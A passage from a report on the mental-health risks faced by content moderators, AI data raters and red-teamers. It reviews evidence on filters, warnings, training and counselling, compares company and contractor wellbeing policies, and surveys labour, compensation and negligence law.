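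Even so, about two-thirds of those who chose greyscale and half of those who chose blur said the filter had made the images less upsetting. An employer who only asked staff whether they liked the filters could easily conclude that they worked.

One possible explanation is that people imagine what they can't see. Participants who saw blurred images reported trying hard to picture the missing details. Another is that the blur was too weak. The researchers had replaced or adjusted any image that people couldn't recognise once blurred, so participants could still tell they were looking at a corpse.

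The experiment can't show whether this blur would affect accuracy at work. Participants in all groups correctly flagged more than 13 of 14 clear violations on average, but the researchers had excluded anyone who missed more than three.

Only about 6% of participants had any moderation experience, and the procedure took around 35 minutes. They saw no videos and viewed every image in one format, whereas Das and colleagues' participants could control how much of each image they saw. Lewitzka and colleagues therefore can't rule out a benefit from adjustable filters or from months of use, but their results make it hard to justify a fixed blur or greyscale setting as a main form of protection.

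Moderators may prefer simpler methods to blurring software. *Content Moderators' Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online* (Spence, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 11 people who reviewed child sexual abuse material. They avoided blurring software because they feared missing something. Instead, they shrank the image, muted the sound and stopped watching as soon as they were sure what the material was. One said the picture alone was "maybe five per cent triggering", but voices made it far worse. This fits Woodhams and Duran's theory that sound makes memories more intrusive, though nobody appears to have tested muting in a trial with moderators.

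### What could replace a filter when the material is text

HateBuffer, a tool designed at the South Korean university KAIST, changes the words in a sentence rather than blurring it, which would make it unreadable. The tool covers the name of the group under attack and uses a language model to rewrite insults in milder terms. Moderators can click on either to see the original wording.

Park and colleagues tested the tool with 80 people, who moderated comments for a fictional news site. One group saw the original comments, one saw them with the targets hidden, one saw milder paraphrases, and one had the full tool. People who used any version of the tool rated the comments as less hateful, but they felt no better and no less tired than those who read the originals. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, and people who saw paraphrases caught slightly more of the hate speech.

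In interviews, participants described the tool as a buffer that gave them time to prepare for the worst comments. As in the Flinders study, people felt protected but the measurements showed no benefit. However, with about 20 people in each group, the test could reliably detect only a very large difference in mood or fatigue, so the tool may still have a modest benefit.

Paraphrasing would suit some jobs better than others. A moderator can often recognise an attack on a minority without reading the exact slur, but a rater who compares two answers for tone or danger has to read the original words, because a paraphrase could remove the difference. It would help red-teamers even less, since they write some of the material themselves. Raters might benefit more from a label such as "describes a sexual assault" before they open a conversation, so that they can prepare or decline it.

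Software can also highlight the offensive passage or explain which rule a post breaks. Both have helped people moderate faster, so moderators would spend less time on each disturbing post. But if their quotas rose to match, they would spend the saved time on more posts.

### Warnings and the right to refuse

A warning can prepare people for disturbing material. It can also let them avoid it, but only if they can refuse the task or stop partway through without losing money or future work.

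To find out why warnings vary so much, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025, *Locating Risk*) interviewed 23 people who had designed tasks for online workers, 16 in industry and seven in universities. Almost all had designed labelling tasks, and nine had asked workers to write attacks on a model. Most said they felt responsible for workers' wellbeing, but they had no shared standard for deciding which tasks needed a warning or what the warning should include.

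Many designers guessed how much workers could tolerate. One assumed that people who use the internet a lot would already be hardened to its content. Another reviewed examples with colleagues to agree on how harmful the material could be. Designers also disagreed about what counted as a warning. Some named hate speech explicitly and explained why it might upset people, while others thought a keyword such as "toxicity" or an honest description of the task was enough. The same material could therefore come with a detailed warning from one designer and almost none from another.

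Some designers worried that warnings would spoil their data, because workers told to expect bias might see more of it and a frank description could put off too many people. One designer deliberately left off a setting that limits a task to workers who have agreed to sensitive content, because the project needed sensitive people. Others thought warnings improved the data, and one had noticed that workers who had not been properly warned gave shorter, vaguer answers.

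Both groups could be right. A study of people's first reactions may need some surprise, but someone who labels a known category of abuse would struggle to do the job without knowing what it is. Even when surprise matters, a study's designer can describe the worst material in general terms without revealing what the study is testing.

Employers and universities rarely required task designers to inform workers about the risks. One designer's company had a department that checked every task before release, but another designer said there would be "no consequences" for failing to inform workers. All the university researchers said their ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules on research with people.

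The designers also had poor information about harm. On one platform, people who left a task early never saw the feedback form, so those who found the material unbearable were the least likely to report it. One designer had stopped asking for feedback because they believed workers exaggerated. Another learned how upsetting a task was only when a worker wrote that it had given him PTSD.

One designer told workers that they could stop a task at any time without penalty, but weakened this protection by not paying them for tasks they left unfinished. A worker who reads a graphic description of suicide nine minutes into a ten-minute task then has a strong reason to finish. Paying for the time already worked would remove most of that pressure at little cost.

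The interviews show why warnings are inconsistent, but not whether better ones would reduce distress. The designers volunteered to discuss risks to workers, and all but one were in the United States, so other designers may take even less care. To test a warning fairly, researchers would have to include the people who avoided the task because of it, since they may have benefited most.

### Training people to be resilient

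Resilience training teaches people to manage stress before it makes them ill. The longest study of it among moderators is by Savio and colleagues at TaskUs, which both employs the moderators and runs the programme. The sessions were held during paid shifts and covered topics such as calming the nervous system, music, teamwork and kinder self-talk. Coaches and licensed professionals used games, role play and creative exercises more than lectures. Attendance was 80–90%.

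The researchers surveyed staff over 18 months and compared people's scores at different points in the job, the last after about 14 months on average. Secondary traumatic stress, the programme's main target, did not reliably change. Three other measures got slightly worse. Burnout rose by 1.2 points and satisfaction from helping others fell by 1.6, both on scales from 10 to 50, and resilience fell by 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 40.

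The researchers also describe perceived stress as stable, but it averaged 12.0 out of 40 among people in their first three months and 15.1 among those with about 14 months' experience. They did not compare the two figures because nobody had answered the stress questions at both points. In a simple comparison of the two groups, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. But the groups had joined at different times and may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that stress rose.

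Savio and colleagues had no comparison group, so the trauma scores might have been just as stable without the programme. They see the stability as a sign that the programme protects people, and point out that the moderators were more resilient than ambulance staff and American combat troops in earlier research. But TaskUs screens applicants for resilience, and the moderators already had high resilience scores in their first three months.

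More than half of the moderators had no score at the third measurement, which makes the result harder to trust. All six authors worked for TaskUs, the moderators' employer. They had no role in running the programme and promised participants that their answers would not affect their jobs, but some participants may still have hesitated to tell company researchers that they were struggling.

The researchers argue that denying moderators the training for the sake of a comparison would be unethical. That objection would be strong if they knew that the training worked. The company could also avoid the problem by introducing a new version in some teams a few months before others, or by comparing the sessions with ordinary paid breaks of the same length. The comparison with breaks would be especially useful, because an hour away from the content might help people however they spent it.

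Evidence from other occupations is more encouraging. Steiger and colleagues report that stress-management programmes using cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, have improved employees' wellbeing. They also report that these programmes worked better than simple distraction, which they found to be the most common form of care for moderators.

### Counselling

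Most of the moderators whom Spence and colleagues interviewed had some kind of wellness service at work, and all said they had found therapy useful. They wanted counsellors with experience of child abuse material, partly because they were afraid of traumatising anyone else. Most preferred mandatory individual sessions, which would also mean that nobody had to single themselves out by asking for help.

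The 15 African moderators interviewed by Abdelkadir and colleagues, by contrast, all found their company's wellness programme unhelpful and doubted that it was confidential.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups were describing different services. The 11 moderators in the first study were based in eight countries, none of them in Africa, and some worked for specialist hotlines for reporting child abuse. Several described sympathetic managers and the freedom to take a break or refuse the worst material for a day. Like the other group, they had some worries about confidentiality. Therapy may help when counsellors are independent, understand the work and have enough time, but achieve little otherwise. Both samples are far too small to show how common each kind of service is.

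Surveys can easily mislead readers about whether counselling works. In Spence's first survey, moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues or had mental health services available, but not if they used those services. This doesn't show that counselling failed, because people usually seek therapy when they feel bad, and those it helped could still look no better than everyone else.

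In other occupations, counselling at work has reduced anxiety, stress and depression for most of the employees who used it, according to research reviewed by Steiger and colleagues. About 80% of employees were satisfied with it. People with severe depression or anxiety may need treatment that an employer's service can't provide, so a company also has to give them access to outside care. Contractors need outside care that they can afford and can continue after their contract ends.

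### Leaving the attacker's role behind

Red-teamers may need different protections, because part of their job is to think like someone they despise. Pendse and colleagues take their suggestions from actors, mental health professionals, conflict photographers and content moderators. Acting is the closest parallel to playing an attacker, and it can affect the people who do it. For example, actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical students began to have similar symptoms in daily life. De-roling is meant to prevent this by reminding performers who they are apart from the character. In debriefing, they talk with others about how it felt to play the part.

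A red-teamer might de-role by thinking of the attacker as a separate person who works alongside them. Some actors use a separate room to mark the end of a performance. A red-teamer who works at home could use a separate computer profile or chat application for attacks and close it at the end of the session. Pendse and colleagues also describe rituals used by journalists, such as imagining putting on a raincoat before they look at traumatic footage.

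Workers can use a routine between characters only if their schedule leaves time for it. Michael Geoffrey Asia, who was paid to play chat personas in Nairobi, could not have used one because he had to switch characters without a pause.

In a debriefing, the team would discuss how it felt to carry out an attack as well as which attacks worked. People might then see that guilt or disgust is a normal reaction and doesn't reflect badly on their character. Pendse and colleagues think secrecy agreements may not cover feelings, so red-teamers from different companies could perhaps hold such discussions together. A worker would want written confirmation that their agreement allows this before relying on it.

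They also recommend varied assignments, an idea from research on social workers, who can become exhausted when all their cases are alike. Variety could give red-teamers a rest from the worst subjects and let them use more of their skills. Companies could pay current or former red-teamers and moderators to support their peers, and employ someone familiar with the work to watch for distress and direct people to help. Companies could also tell red-teamers which safety features resulted from their attacks. This might ease moral injury if the company fixes the problems they find.

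Of these ideas, peer support has the best evidence. Moderators in Spence's interviews and survey valued talking to colleagues or were less distressed when they did. But that evidence comes from people who mostly review material, and less distressed people may also find it easier to talk. Peer support can also strain colleagues, which troubled one person Ren and colleagues interviewed in China. A group that discusses reactions without repeating graphic details might reduce that strain.

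No published trial appears to have tested de-roling, debriefing or varied assignments on red-teamers. Kim and colleagues gave their Korean volunteers a meditation break and a debriefing but did not measure mood again afterwards, so the results can't show whether either helped. They describe psychological research on red-teamers' mental health as limited.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest extending the protections used in moderation to red-teaming. This is sensible for paid breaks, confidential counselling and the right to refuse a task, because they are unlikely to do harm. There is less reason to extend image filters, because they have not clearly worked for the material they were designed for. No trial of these measures addressed workers' attachment to a model or their uncertainty about what the model is.

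| Measure | Target harm | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated filtering | Exposure to disturbing posts | Hash matching spares people repeat viewing of known images | Health of the moderators left with the hard cases |
| Automated red-teaming | Strain of inventing attacks | None on workers' health | Whether people's remaining work becomes worse |
| Daily limits and rotation | Build-up of exposure | Surveys linking daily exposure to distress | No trial and no known safe limit |
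| Blurring and greyscale | Distress and intrusive images | Two experiments with 674 people, with no clear benefit | Adjustable filters in long-term use by moderators |
| Rewriting text | Distress from hate speech | One experiment with 80 people, with no benefit to mood or fatigue | Larger trials, and a version that suits raters |
| Warnings and the right to refuse | Unexpected or unwanted exposure | Interviews with 23 task designers | Whether better warnings reduce distress |
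| Resilience training | Secondary trauma and burnout | 311 moderators followed by their employer, with stable trauma scores | An independent trial with a comparison group |
| Counselling | Existing distress or illness | Good results in other occupations, and conflicting accounts from moderators | Whether moderators recover with it |
| Peer support | Isolation and distress | Interviews, and a survey linking talking to colleagues with less distress | Whether the talking causes the improvement |
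| De-roling, debriefing and varied assignments | Guilt and strain from playing an attacker | Practice among actors and social workers | Any test on red-teamers |

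## What AI companies and their contractors do

Several AI companies say workers who handle harmful material should have warnings, paid breaks, counselling or the right to refuse a task. The companies mostly leave it to contractor firms to provide these protections, and many workers say they never got them.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI has acknowledged that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause red-teamers psychological harm. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) call mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent "crucial", and are especially concerned about people from marginalised groups. But they don't explain who provides the care, how long it lasts or whether a red-teamer can turn down a subject. They recommend telling red-teamers about the model, its safeguards, the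 risks to test and how to record results, but their list doesn't include a warning about upsetting material. OpenAI promises to pay members of its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts, for the projects they join.

Google's rules are much more specific, but they are for content moderation. In its Wellness Standards for Sensitive Content Moderation, online by April 2024, Google tells suppliers to name the work in job descriptions and give interviewees examples of the content. Moderators should spend no more than five hours a day on sensitive material and receive full pay for the rest of the shift. Licensed clinicians should offer confidential sessions of at least 45 minutes during every shift. Using these services should not affect anyone's performance rating.

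The five-hour limit would make little difference to many moderators, since both groups that Gauthier and colleagues studied already averaged less than that. Google says it will periodically check whether suppliers follow the standards and may reconsider their contracts if they don't, but it makes suppliers "solely responsible" for running the work safely and for giving moderators access to care.

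Anthropic includes its promise in its vendor contracts. Its *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) requires firms that supply crowd workers to meet the "minimum expectations" in a separate wellbeing standard, but only to "consider" the best practices. Anthropic can end the contract immediately if a vendor breaks this rule, but it would first have to learn of the breach. The audit clause lets Anthropic examine the finished work at any time. It gives no similar right to inspect working conditions, although vendors must make reasonable efforts to answer Anthropic's due-diligence questions.

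The vendor must also cover Anthropic's costs if one of the vendor's workers makes a claim against Anthropic, unless the claim arises from following Anthropic's written instructions. This gives vendors a financial reason to look after their workers, but it weakens Anthropic's financial reason to do so.

Google DeepMind's published rules on buying human-made data are mainly about pay. They come from its work with Partnership on AI, a non-profit that writes guidance for the industry. According to Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*, DeepMind forbids its researchers to reject large batches of work without a reason and pays people for their time unless there is clear evidence of fraud. If DeepMind also pays for time spent on unfinished tasks, workers could stop partway through without losing pay.

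The table compares these promises with those of two contractor firms, Scale AI and Appen. "Not stated" means only that the sources discussed here don't mention the point. Anthropic's separate wellbeing standard, for example, may fill some of the gaps in its contract.

| | Google (moderation) | Anthropic (vendor contract) | OpenAI (outside red-teamers) | Scale AI | Appen (Philippine site) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
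| Warning before the work | In job descriptions and interviews | Not stated | Calls informed consent crucial | Says it always warns workers | Screening and sample tasks |
| Refusal without penalty | Requests should not affect pay or ratings | Not stated | Not stated | Can stop any task; effect on later work not stated | Can request a transfer; effect on pay not stated |
| Limit on exposure | Five hours a day | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Rotation, but no stated hourly limit |
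| Specialist care | Licensed clinicians, through suppliers | Not stated | Calls mental health resources crucial | Mental health resources and a hotline | Outside counsellors |
| Contract workers covered | Those with a badge or systems access | Crowd workers | Yes | Yes | Project-based employees |
| Care after leaving | At least six months | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Two weeks |
| Published wellbeing data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Only in an outside assessment |

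The table does not cover supplier rules at Meta, Microsoft or xAI. Meta has said it requires contractors to provide round-the-clock support on site. In a paper co-written by a Microsoft researcher, Pendse and colleagues call red-teamers' unmet mental health needs "a critical workplace safety concern", but the paper is not Microsoft policy.

Some of the missing wellbeing data may already exist. Google tells suppliers to survey moderators at least once a year and share the combined results with the moderators, but it does not tell suppliers to publish anything. Companies have published little of this data. The main exceptions are Anthropic's brief account of how its early red-teamers felt and TaskUs's study of its own moderators.

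Outside researchers have tried to make AI developers disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on how open they are. One indicator covers the pay, location and protections of the people who create or label data. Anthropic got no point for it. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the assessors found "significant information" about protections but nothing on pay. Anthropic has, however, given the news agency AFP a minimum hourly rate for its labellers. Earning the point doesn't show that a developer's workers are treated well, because a developer could have earned it by admitting that it didn't know how they were treated.

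### Workers whom the rules may miss

A rater can do the same work as a moderator without getting a moderator's protections. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a newspaper interview with Sawyer, who became a "generalist rater" for Google's AI products in March 2024 through the contractor GlobalLogic. At first she only occasionally had to moderate distressing text and images, but eventually she did nothing else. She said that nobody had warned her or asked for her consent, and that neither her job title nor the job description mentioned moderation. She had ten minutes for each task. She described anxiety and panic attacks, and said her employer offered no mental health support.

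Google's definition of sensitive moderation includes any job that requires reviewing graphic, violent or sexual content, so it seems to fit Sawyer's work. If the standards applied to her and her account is right, her employer ignored several of them. But the standards cover only people with a badge or access to Google's systems, and it is unclear from the interview whether she had either.

That condition could exclude more people over time. In April 2024 Google announced that it would limit vendors' access to its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Google scraps minimum wage, benefits rules for suppliers, firms* (2024). It also stopped requiring American suppliers to provide health insurance and pay at least $15 an hour. Google said it was responding to changes in labour regulation. Workers who lost their access could also lose their cover under the wellness standards, though nothing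 shows that Google meant to reduce mental health protection. Google could avoid this by basing cover on the material workers have to look at.

### Whether workers can refuse

Scale AI has responded to complaints about its Outlier platform by saying that workers don't have to continue with a task that makes them uncomfortable. But workers who aren't warned about disturbing material can stop only after being exposed to some of it. A doctoral student told The Guardian that workers on one project had been promised no nudity or gore, but the student was then asked to transcribe the soundtrack of a pornographic video.

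Red-teamers on such platforms may face stricter rules. Best of AI's *Docs show how freelancers test AI by creating 'harmful' prompts* (2025) summarises a Business Insider article about leaked documents. Freelancers wrote prompts about suicide, abuse and terrorism. They had access to wellness support but could not opt out of a risk category once assigned to it. The summary is short and second-hand, so it may leave out exceptions to these rules.

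Scale AI's statement and the leaked rule could both be accurate. A worker might be allowed to abandon any task, or the whole project, but not to stay on the project and avoid one subject. Someone who has lost a relative to suicide would then have to choose between writing about suicide and losing the work. Leaving may also mean more unpaid hours. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, reports that Outlier does not pay for most of the time spent on training and meetings.

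Under Google's rule, a supplier has one working day to acknowledge a worker's request to stop moderating. It must consider other work for that person but does not have to find any. Promises that workers can refuse this work also do little to protect people who become too ill to meet their targets. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) spoke to several moderators who had been dismissed for missing targets, including one in Honduras who lost the job during a severe mental health crisis.

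A company could show that workers can safely refuse tasks by publishing how many ask to stop, how many of those get other work and how many still have a job six months later. None of the companies in the table appears to have published these figures.

### What inspectors found at Appen

Appen supplies labelled data to companies such as Amazon and Nvidia. It let Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based research project that rates working conditions, visit its site in Imus, near Manila. The researchers studied its policies, interviewed 14 workers and surveyed 129 of the roughly 1,400 data workers there. Appen scored 4 out of 10, with points for paying the minimum wage, for fair management and for giving workers a collective voice. It got no point for safe conditions, which in Fairwork's system means that the researchers had too little evidence of compliance, not that they had proved conditions unsafe.

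The company made 15 changes during the assessment. Content moderators now get ten extra days of paid leave and three individual mental health check-ins a year. They also get a psychological assessment, which new moderators have before they start. Recruiters follow a standard procedure for explaining the risks, and moderators try 20 sample tasks before they begin. An outside agency provides counselling. Fairwork describes this in one passage as a round-the-clock service and in another as a single session with a psychologist, so it is unclear how much help a moderator can get.

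Productivity rules can undermine these protections. Workers are supposed to have two paid 15-minute breaks a day, but on some projects they must also log eight hours of "tool time", and the software counts them as idle after two minutes without activity. Anyone who takes both breaks would need eight and a half hours to reach that target, not counting lunch. One woman said she asked colleagues to click her mouse while she went to the toilet. A man said a colleague had received a warning for resting his eyes. These two workers were labelling data, so the strain didn't depend on disturbing content.

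Moderators can blur images, but Appen's managers acknowledged that moderators have to remove the blur when it prevents an accurate decision. Moderators can also ask to change projects, though Fairwork found that many workers felt they had little real choice about accepting assignments. When a client has no work for them, Appen can send people home without pay. The managers said this usually lasts no more than a week, but one worker described going unpaid for months. Workers who fear this have a good reason not to object to their assignments.

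The survey ended in early February 2025, before Appen introduced the psychological assessments in April and the regular check-ins in June, so it can't show whether either helped. The score also applies only to employees at one site, while Appen says it has more than a million freelancers elsewhere. For them, Appen promises in its *Crowd Code of Ethics* to "support and promote contractor wellness", which is much vaguer than the programme at Imus.

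Conditions on online platforms may be worse. Fairwork (2025) also rated 16 of these platforms, including Amazon Mechanical Turk and Scale AI's Remotasks, and most scored two points or fewer out of ten. The ratings cover many kinds of freelance work and are not a measure of psychological safety.

AI companies could ask about these problems before choosing a contractor. Partnership on AI (2024) suggests asking vendors how workers can change projects, how they can complain, and how many quit or were dismissed in the past year. Turnover could reveal harm that surveys of current staff miss. But a vendor's managers may describe a transfer policy that workers are afraid to use, as the interviews at Appen suggest, so a client would also need to speak to workers without their managers present.

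### The union's stricter rules

In June 2025 an alliance of content moderators' unions published eight protocols and called on TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI to adopt them throughout their supply chains. UNI Global Union, which supports the alliance, sets them out in *The People Behind the Screens*.

- **Exposure:** no more than one hour a day and five hours a week on the worst content.
- **Targets:** no quotas for the worst content, and no performance measures that discourage blurring.
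- **Training:** paid training for moderators and managers, and secrecy agreements that leave people free to discuss their health and working conditions.
- **Care:** independent therapists, and support for at least 24 months after the contract ends.
- **Employment:** permanent contracts and a living wage.
- **Safety committees:** elected worker representatives who help to identify risks and check protections.
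- **Migrant workers:** legal help with permits, and housing that the employer does not control.
- **Unions:** freedom to organise and bargain collectively.

The union's exposure limit of one hour a day is far stricter than Google's, which would allow 25 hours in a five-day week. However, the union's limit is for "egregious" content, while Google's includes anything graphic, violent or sexual. UNI Global Union says its limit mirrors good practice in emergency services. Its examples from those services include rotation, debriefing and time away from traumatic assignments, but no hourly limit. The one-hour limit is a cautious choice that has not been tested as a threshold.

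Limiting each person to three hours a day on the worst material would also be expensive, because a team would need about three times as many people to review the same amount.

UNI Global Union asks for less counselling time than Google does. It wants moderators to have access to a 45-minute individual session each month, while Google tells suppliers to make sessions of that length available during every shift. The union puts more emphasis on who controls the counselling, and wants to help manage the therapists. One moderator told the union that the therapist was there only "to assess if we're still fit to work".

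The biggest practical difference may be in how long care lasts after the job ends. Appen offers two weeks, Google asks for at least six months and the union wants two years. If a moderator's symptoms began on their last day at Appen, the company's counselling would end before the symptoms had lasted long enough for a PTSD diagnosis. Alex Kairu, one of the Kenyan labellers who worked on OpenAI's filter, moved straight to labelling images of cars while his mental health was getting worse. In an extract from The Guardian's *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, he says he wishes someone had followed up to ask what he was going through.

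In *New Global Safety Standards Aim to Protect AI’s Most Traumatized Workers* (Perrigo, 2025), Telus, which moderates TikTok videos in Turkey, said it believed it already complied with all eight protocols. It estimated that less than 5% of the TikTok content its moderators review is disturbing. If disturbing videos took as long to review as others, that would be under 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, well within the union's limit. But some moderators may see much more than the average. UNI Global Union describes a team leader at an unnamed company who gave all the sexually explicit content to one worker.

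Berfin Sirin Tunc, a moderator for Telus in Turkey, said she had 150 minutes of wellness breaks a week but felt pressure to return to work whenever she took one. Telus said every eight-hour shift includes at least 90 minutes of mandatory breaks. Both figures may be right, because the company's could include lunch and ordinary breaks. According to UNI Global Union, Telus lists employees unionising as a business risk in its annual report, and news reports say it dismissed moderators in Turkey who tried to organise. These accounts make it harder to accept the company's claim that it respects unions.

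Another outsourcing company, Teleperformance, signed a global agreement with UNI Global Union in 2022, and its moderators in Colombia have since won a collective agreement. Such agreements give workers a way to challenge their employer when it breaks a promise, which a voluntary policy may not. But the union's report includes no before-and-after figures on the moderators' health.

### Attachment and confusion about the model

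None of the policies described here mentions workers who grow attached to a model or become unsure what it is. Google's standards apply to people who review graphic or otherwise disturbing content, so they would not cover a tester who spends all day in friendly conversation with a chatbot. Ahmad and colleagues don't mention attachment among the risks of red-teaming, although three months earlier OpenAI had reported possible signs of it in people testing GPT-4o.

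In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million in grants for independent research on AI and mental health, and received more than 1,000 applications. The research could eventually help testers, but it doesn't provide them with anyone to talk to now. Companies may have unpublished internal guidance. A general counselling service could also help with these problems if its staff understood them, but a tester might hesitate to use it when every example in the company's wellness training is about violence or abuse.

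## What the law requires, and whom it leaves out

Legal rights are harder to withdraw than a wellness policy, which a company can rewrite whenever it likes and a worker often has no way to enforce. Safety law requires employers to prevent harm, compensation schemes pay people whose work has made them ill, and negligence law lets injured people sue for damages. Newer rules on platform work extend some protection to people who get their tasks online. But many of these rights depend on having an employment contract, and they are hard to use against a client company in another country.

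### The duty to prevent harm

In the EU, a 1989 framework directive requires employers to protect workers' health "in every aspect related to the work". According to OSHwiki, this includes mental health, although the directive doesn't mention it explicitly. Employers have to assess risks before anyone falls ill, deal with them at source, and put measures that protect everyone ahead of those that depend on the individual. An employer who sets an exhausting quota and then offers a course on stress has arguably put the individual measure first. A worker who complains to a labour inspector has to identify a hazard but doesn't need to be ill.

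The directive covers only employed workers. According to OSHwiki, self-employed reviewers are responsible for their own safety, even if the client has introduced protective measures. Other countries differ in which workers they cover.

| | Main law | Mental harm | Self-employed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Framework Directive (1989) | Included by implication | Generally left out |
| Great Britain | Health and Safety at Work Act (1974) | Included | A business must not put them at risk |
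| Australia | Model work health and safety laws | Explicit rules since 2022 | Included, as are subcontractors |
| United States | Occupational Safety and Health Act (1970) | No specific federal standard | Left out |
| Kenya | Occupational Safety and Health Act (2007) | General duty to protect health | Included on the company's premises, but unclear at home |

Australia's rules suit this work best. Under regulations that most states and territories have adopted, a business must manage psychosocial hazards, meaning features of how work is designed or managed that can damage mental health. It has to consider how long, how often and how severely workers are exposed, and how different hazards combine. A moderation company would have to assess the videos its moderators watch together with the quotas they must meet. The duty also extends to people whose work a business directs or influences, so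 a platform that sets a contractor's targets could be responsible for their effects. But Australian inspectors have no authority over offices in other countries, such as those in Manila.

American federal law is much weaker on this point. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause "death or serious physical harm". A moderator with nightmares and panic attacks would have to argue that the job endangers life or physical health. Employees can complain to the federal regulator, but they can't sue their employer under the Act.

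Secrecy agreements make these duties harder to enforce, because inspectors rely on workers to tell them what happens at work. In Britain, a contract can't stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure, such as one about a danger to health. A worker who doesn't know this, or who needs the next contract, may still keep quiet.

In many countries, making sexual images of children is a crime even if the purpose is to find a fault in an AI model. In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to let authorised developers and child-safety organisations test models for such images. It promised that experts would help design safeguards, including support for the researchers' wellbeing. Few legal measures consider testers' mental health. This promise did, but it gave testers no right to any particular kind of care.

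### Compensation for illness caused by work

Compensation schemes pay for treatment or lost earnings without requiring workers to prove that their employer was at fault. But workers still have to show that the work caused their illness, which is harder for depression than for a broken arm on a building site because depression can have several causes.

Under Spain's social security law, an illness that is not on the official list of occupational diseases can count as a work accident if work was its only cause. In January 2024 a labour court in Barcelona applied this rule to a moderator who had reviewed Facebook and Instagram posts for a subsidiary of Telus, finding that his work was the sole trigger of his illness. The court ruled only on how to classify his sick leave, not on whether Meta had been negligent.

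People with a history of mental illness may struggle to pass this test, because an insurer can point to another possible cause. More than half of the Seattle moderators whom Gauthier and colleagues studied had such a history.

California's test is less strict. A worker needs a recognised psychiatric diagnosis and must generally show that events at work contributed more than all other causes combined. The worker must also have worked for the employer for at least six months, unless a sudden and extraordinary event caused the illness. Someone who moves between short contracts with different firms could fail the six-month condition.

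The diagnosis requirement also affects red-teamers. Moral injury alone would not qualify. Someone who had seen only model-generated abuse might not be diagnosed with PTSD, but a diagnosis of depression could still support a claim.

Workers' compensation in Florida generally doesn't cover a mental injury unless the worker also has a physical injury that needs treatment. There is an exception for first responders such as police officers and paramedics, but not for moderators. Two people made ill by the same video could therefore be entitled to different compensation in different American states.

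Since 2024, the workers' compensation scheme in the Australian state of Victoria has generally excluded stress and burnout caused by events that are a normal part of the job, unless those events are traumatic. A moderator with PTSD could therefore qualify, while a rater exhausted by tight deadlines probably could not. Britain's state benefit for industrial injuries covers accidents and a list of mainly physical diseases, so it usually doesn't cover psychological harm that builds up gradually.

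Employees often give up the right to sue their employer for negligence in return for these schemes. In California and Kenya, this generally applies to any employee who is entitled to compensation. The rule doesn't necessarily protect a client company that never employed the worker, which gives lawyers a reason to sue the client.

### Suing for negligence

To win a negligence case, a worker usually has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a serious enough injury. When the injury is a mental illness, courts often focus on whether the company should have foreseen the harm.

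English and Australian courts have approached an employer's duty to protect workers' mental health differently. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the English Court of Appeal held that no occupation should be treated as intrinsically dangerous to mental health. An employer can usually assume that staff can cope with the normal pressures of the job unless it has reason to know otherwise. The court added that an employer who offers a confidential counselling service is unlikely to be in breach of its duty, so a moderation company could try to use even a poor wellness programme as a defence.

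In *Kozarov v Victoria* (2022), the High Court of Australia considered the case of a lawyer who developed PTSD while prosecuting sexual offences, many of them against children. It held that the risk was so obvious from the nature of the work that her employer had to protect her from the start, without waiting for signs of distress. She also had to show that better protection would have made a difference. The court found that she would probably have agreed to move to other work if someone had explained the danger to her, rejecting the employer's argument that she would have refused.

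*Kozarov* would help a moderator in Australia more than *Hatton* would help one in England. But an English moderator could also cite a later case about a prison officer who had dealt with suicides. The Court of Appeal held that the harm was foreseeable because the employer had recognised the risk in its own guidance. A company that screens applicants for resilience and warns them about trauma would find it hard to claim that it had never expected anyone to become ill.

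The best-known American case, *Scola v. Facebook*, was settled without a ruling on these questions. Moderators employed by contractors claimed that Facebook had failed to protect them from psychological harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to about 11,250 people who had worked in California, Arizona, Texas or Florida. That would average about $4,600 each before legal fees. Everyone was due at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could get much more. Facebook also agreed to provide more counselling and tools that muted sound or showed videos in black and white.

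*Schuster v. Scale AI* raises similar arguments about people who train chatbots. *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, a summary on a case-tracking website, dates the filing to 17 January 2025. Six contractors sued on behalf of a wider group, alleging that they had developed PTSD, depression and anxiety. According to Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, some say they had to talk with a chatbot for hours about traumatic subjects while it kept asking follow-up questions. They also allege moral injury and "institutional betrayal", meaning that an organisation they depended on failed to protect them.

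The plaintiffs are suing for negligence and under California's unfair competition law. The unfair competition claim can stop a business practice or recover money the company wrongly obtained, but not damages for psychological injury, so the negligence claim matters more. Scale AI has said it warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them stop. No court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations are true.

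Contractor status excludes workers from compensation schemes, but it also frees them from the rule that stops employees from suing their employer. If a court decided that Scale AI's contractors were really employees, the company could argue that they should have claimed compensation instead. However, California lets employees sue an employer that had no compensation insurance for them, and it presumes that the employer was negligent. A company that wrongly labelled its staff as contractors could therefore be worse off than one that had insured them.

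Under California law, a company that wants to treat someone as a contractor generally has to prove that the person works free of its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade. A company whose business is selling human feedback would find it hard to prove that the people who provide the feedback do work outside that business.

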